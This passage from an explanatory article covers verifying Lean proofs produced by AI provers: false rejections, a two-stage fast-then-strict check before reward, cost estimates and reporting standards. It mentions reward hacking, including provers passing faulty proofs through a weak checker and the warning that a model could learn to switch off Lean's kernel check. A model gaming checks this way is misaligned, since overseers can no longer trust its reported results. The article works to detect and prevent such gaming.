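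Requiring several kernels to agree can create false rejections. lean4lean rejected seven of the 150 valid tests, and con-leche and con-ron each declined six. Many of the tests are unusual cases designed to strain a kernel, and all three kernels could check all of Mathlib, so problems with ordinary proofs are probably much rarer. A harness should still send disagreements to a person instead of recording them as failed proofs.

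Checking proofs with a second kernel need not add much time. The official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda took 16.0 minutes, and the fastest kernel, nano-lean, took 63 seconds.

### When strict rules reject legitimate proofs

GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions and found that 11 used `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler. All the others passed. In one of the 11, the tactic only counted the elements of a small set, so the result was probably right. But external checkers can't confirm such a calculation because they have no access to the compiler.

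Rules about the text of a proof are less precise. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) rejects any attempt that contains `axiom` or `local instance`. The ban on `local instance` blocks Rute's trick with the plus sign, but it also blocks harmless local instances. The ban on `axiom`, if it is a plain text search, would reject a proof that cites `Classical.axiomOfChoice`, an ordinary theorem in Lean's library. Checking the axioms and statement after compilation avoids both problems.

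Comparing statements can also cause false rejections. In Rute's discussion, Thomas Zhu said the Seed-Prover team first looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and unusual axioms. For the final results, the team also checked that each proved theorem matched the original statement. That check wrongly rejected a few proofs, for example because adding `open Classical` at the top of a file had changed how Lean interpreted the statement. The team inspected these cases by hand.

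Rute argues that a strict checker may reject a few legitimate proofs as long as it never accepts a faulty one. This is reasonable for a final score, where a person can review a handful of disputed proofs. In training, nobody can review thousands of disputed proofs per step, so it is better to tell the model the rules in advance and measure how many valid proofs they exclude.

### A fast check during search, a strict one before reward

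Running comparator on every tactic would be far too slow. In Rute's discussion *FRO's new verifier* (2025), comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, reported that comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Böving considered this acceptable for final judging but not for training. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a team waits for verdicts.

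However, only proofs that pass a fast check need the strict one. Milikic and colleagues trained on 1,024 attempts per step, and Lean accepted about 64% of the attempts they sampled. At 20 seconds each, those 655 proofs would need 3.6 hours of processor time, or about three and a half minutes on 64 cores. The rest of each training step took about ten and a half minutes. If only 2% of attempts passed, there would be about 20 proofs to check, and the strict check would take about 20 seconds. It is therefore cheapest on hard theorems, where false acceptances do the most damage. (These estimates assume that running many checks at once doesn't slow them down.)

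Because the strict check is slower, a harness can work in two stages. The fast stage keeps Mathlib in memory and checks tactics during the search, possibly piece by piece, as LeanTree does. When the search finds a complete proof, the harness writes it to a separate file and runs the strict check. The proof earns a reward, enters the training data or counts towards a score only if it passes this check.

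Suppose a model proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts. The fast stage rejects 5% of correct proofs and accepts 1% of faulty ones. Of the proofs that reach it, the strict stage rejects 0.5% of the correct ones and accepts 1% of the faulty ones. In 10,000 attempts, the fast stage accepts 190 correct proofs and 98 faulty ones. After the strict stage, about 189 correct proofs and one faulty one remain. The share of accepted proofs that are faulty falls from 34% to 0.5%, while the false-rejection rate rises from 5% to about 5.5%.

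The second stage can't recover the ten correct proofs that the first stage rejected. It also doesn't help when the formal statement is wrong or when both stages share a fault.

The harness can speed up the strict stage by treating theorems from a trusted copy of Mathlib as permitted axioms, which avoids rechecking their proofs. Böving was reluctant to include such a mode in comparator, because people would no longer know what a pass meant. Another participant asked that any faster version at least have a different name.

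Running the strict check on every proof before rewarding it is safer than running it once a night or on only a sample of accepted proofs. A nightly or sampled check may reveal a fault, but it leaves most of the false rewards in place. If a trick passes the fast check eight times in 100 training steps and the team rechecks a tenth of accepted proofs, it has a 57% chance of catching the trick at least once, and about nine in ten of the false proofs still earn a reward. Rute warns that a model could even learn to switch off Lean's kernel check if doing so made more proofs pass.

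### What a paper should report

A reader needs to know exactly what was run, including the versions of Lean, Mathlib, the harness and the benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that several versions of miniF2F are in wide use and that papers often don't identify the one used. Ravi and colleagues set a good example by reporting Lean 4.25.2, the exact version of Mathlib, and a limit of 40 turns per problem.

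A paper should also state the time and memory limits, how the harness treats an attempt that exceeds them, and how many attempts ended in a timeout or crash. If it releases the accepted proofs, other people can recheck them, as they did with DeepSeek's.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs, measured at the start and end of training. For a Lean prover, a team can find the false-rejection rate by auditing rejections. It can estimate the false-acceptance rate by strictly rechecking every accepted proof and dividing the number of false acceptances this detects by the number of faulty attempts. Both rates need an uncertainty interval, and reporting them separately for each kind of error helps because an average can hide a recurring error.

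They also recommend reporting a more reliable measure of success alongside the training reward. For a prover, this could be the share of attempts that pass the strict check. If the reward keeps rising while that share stays flat, the model has probably found a fault in the faster checker.
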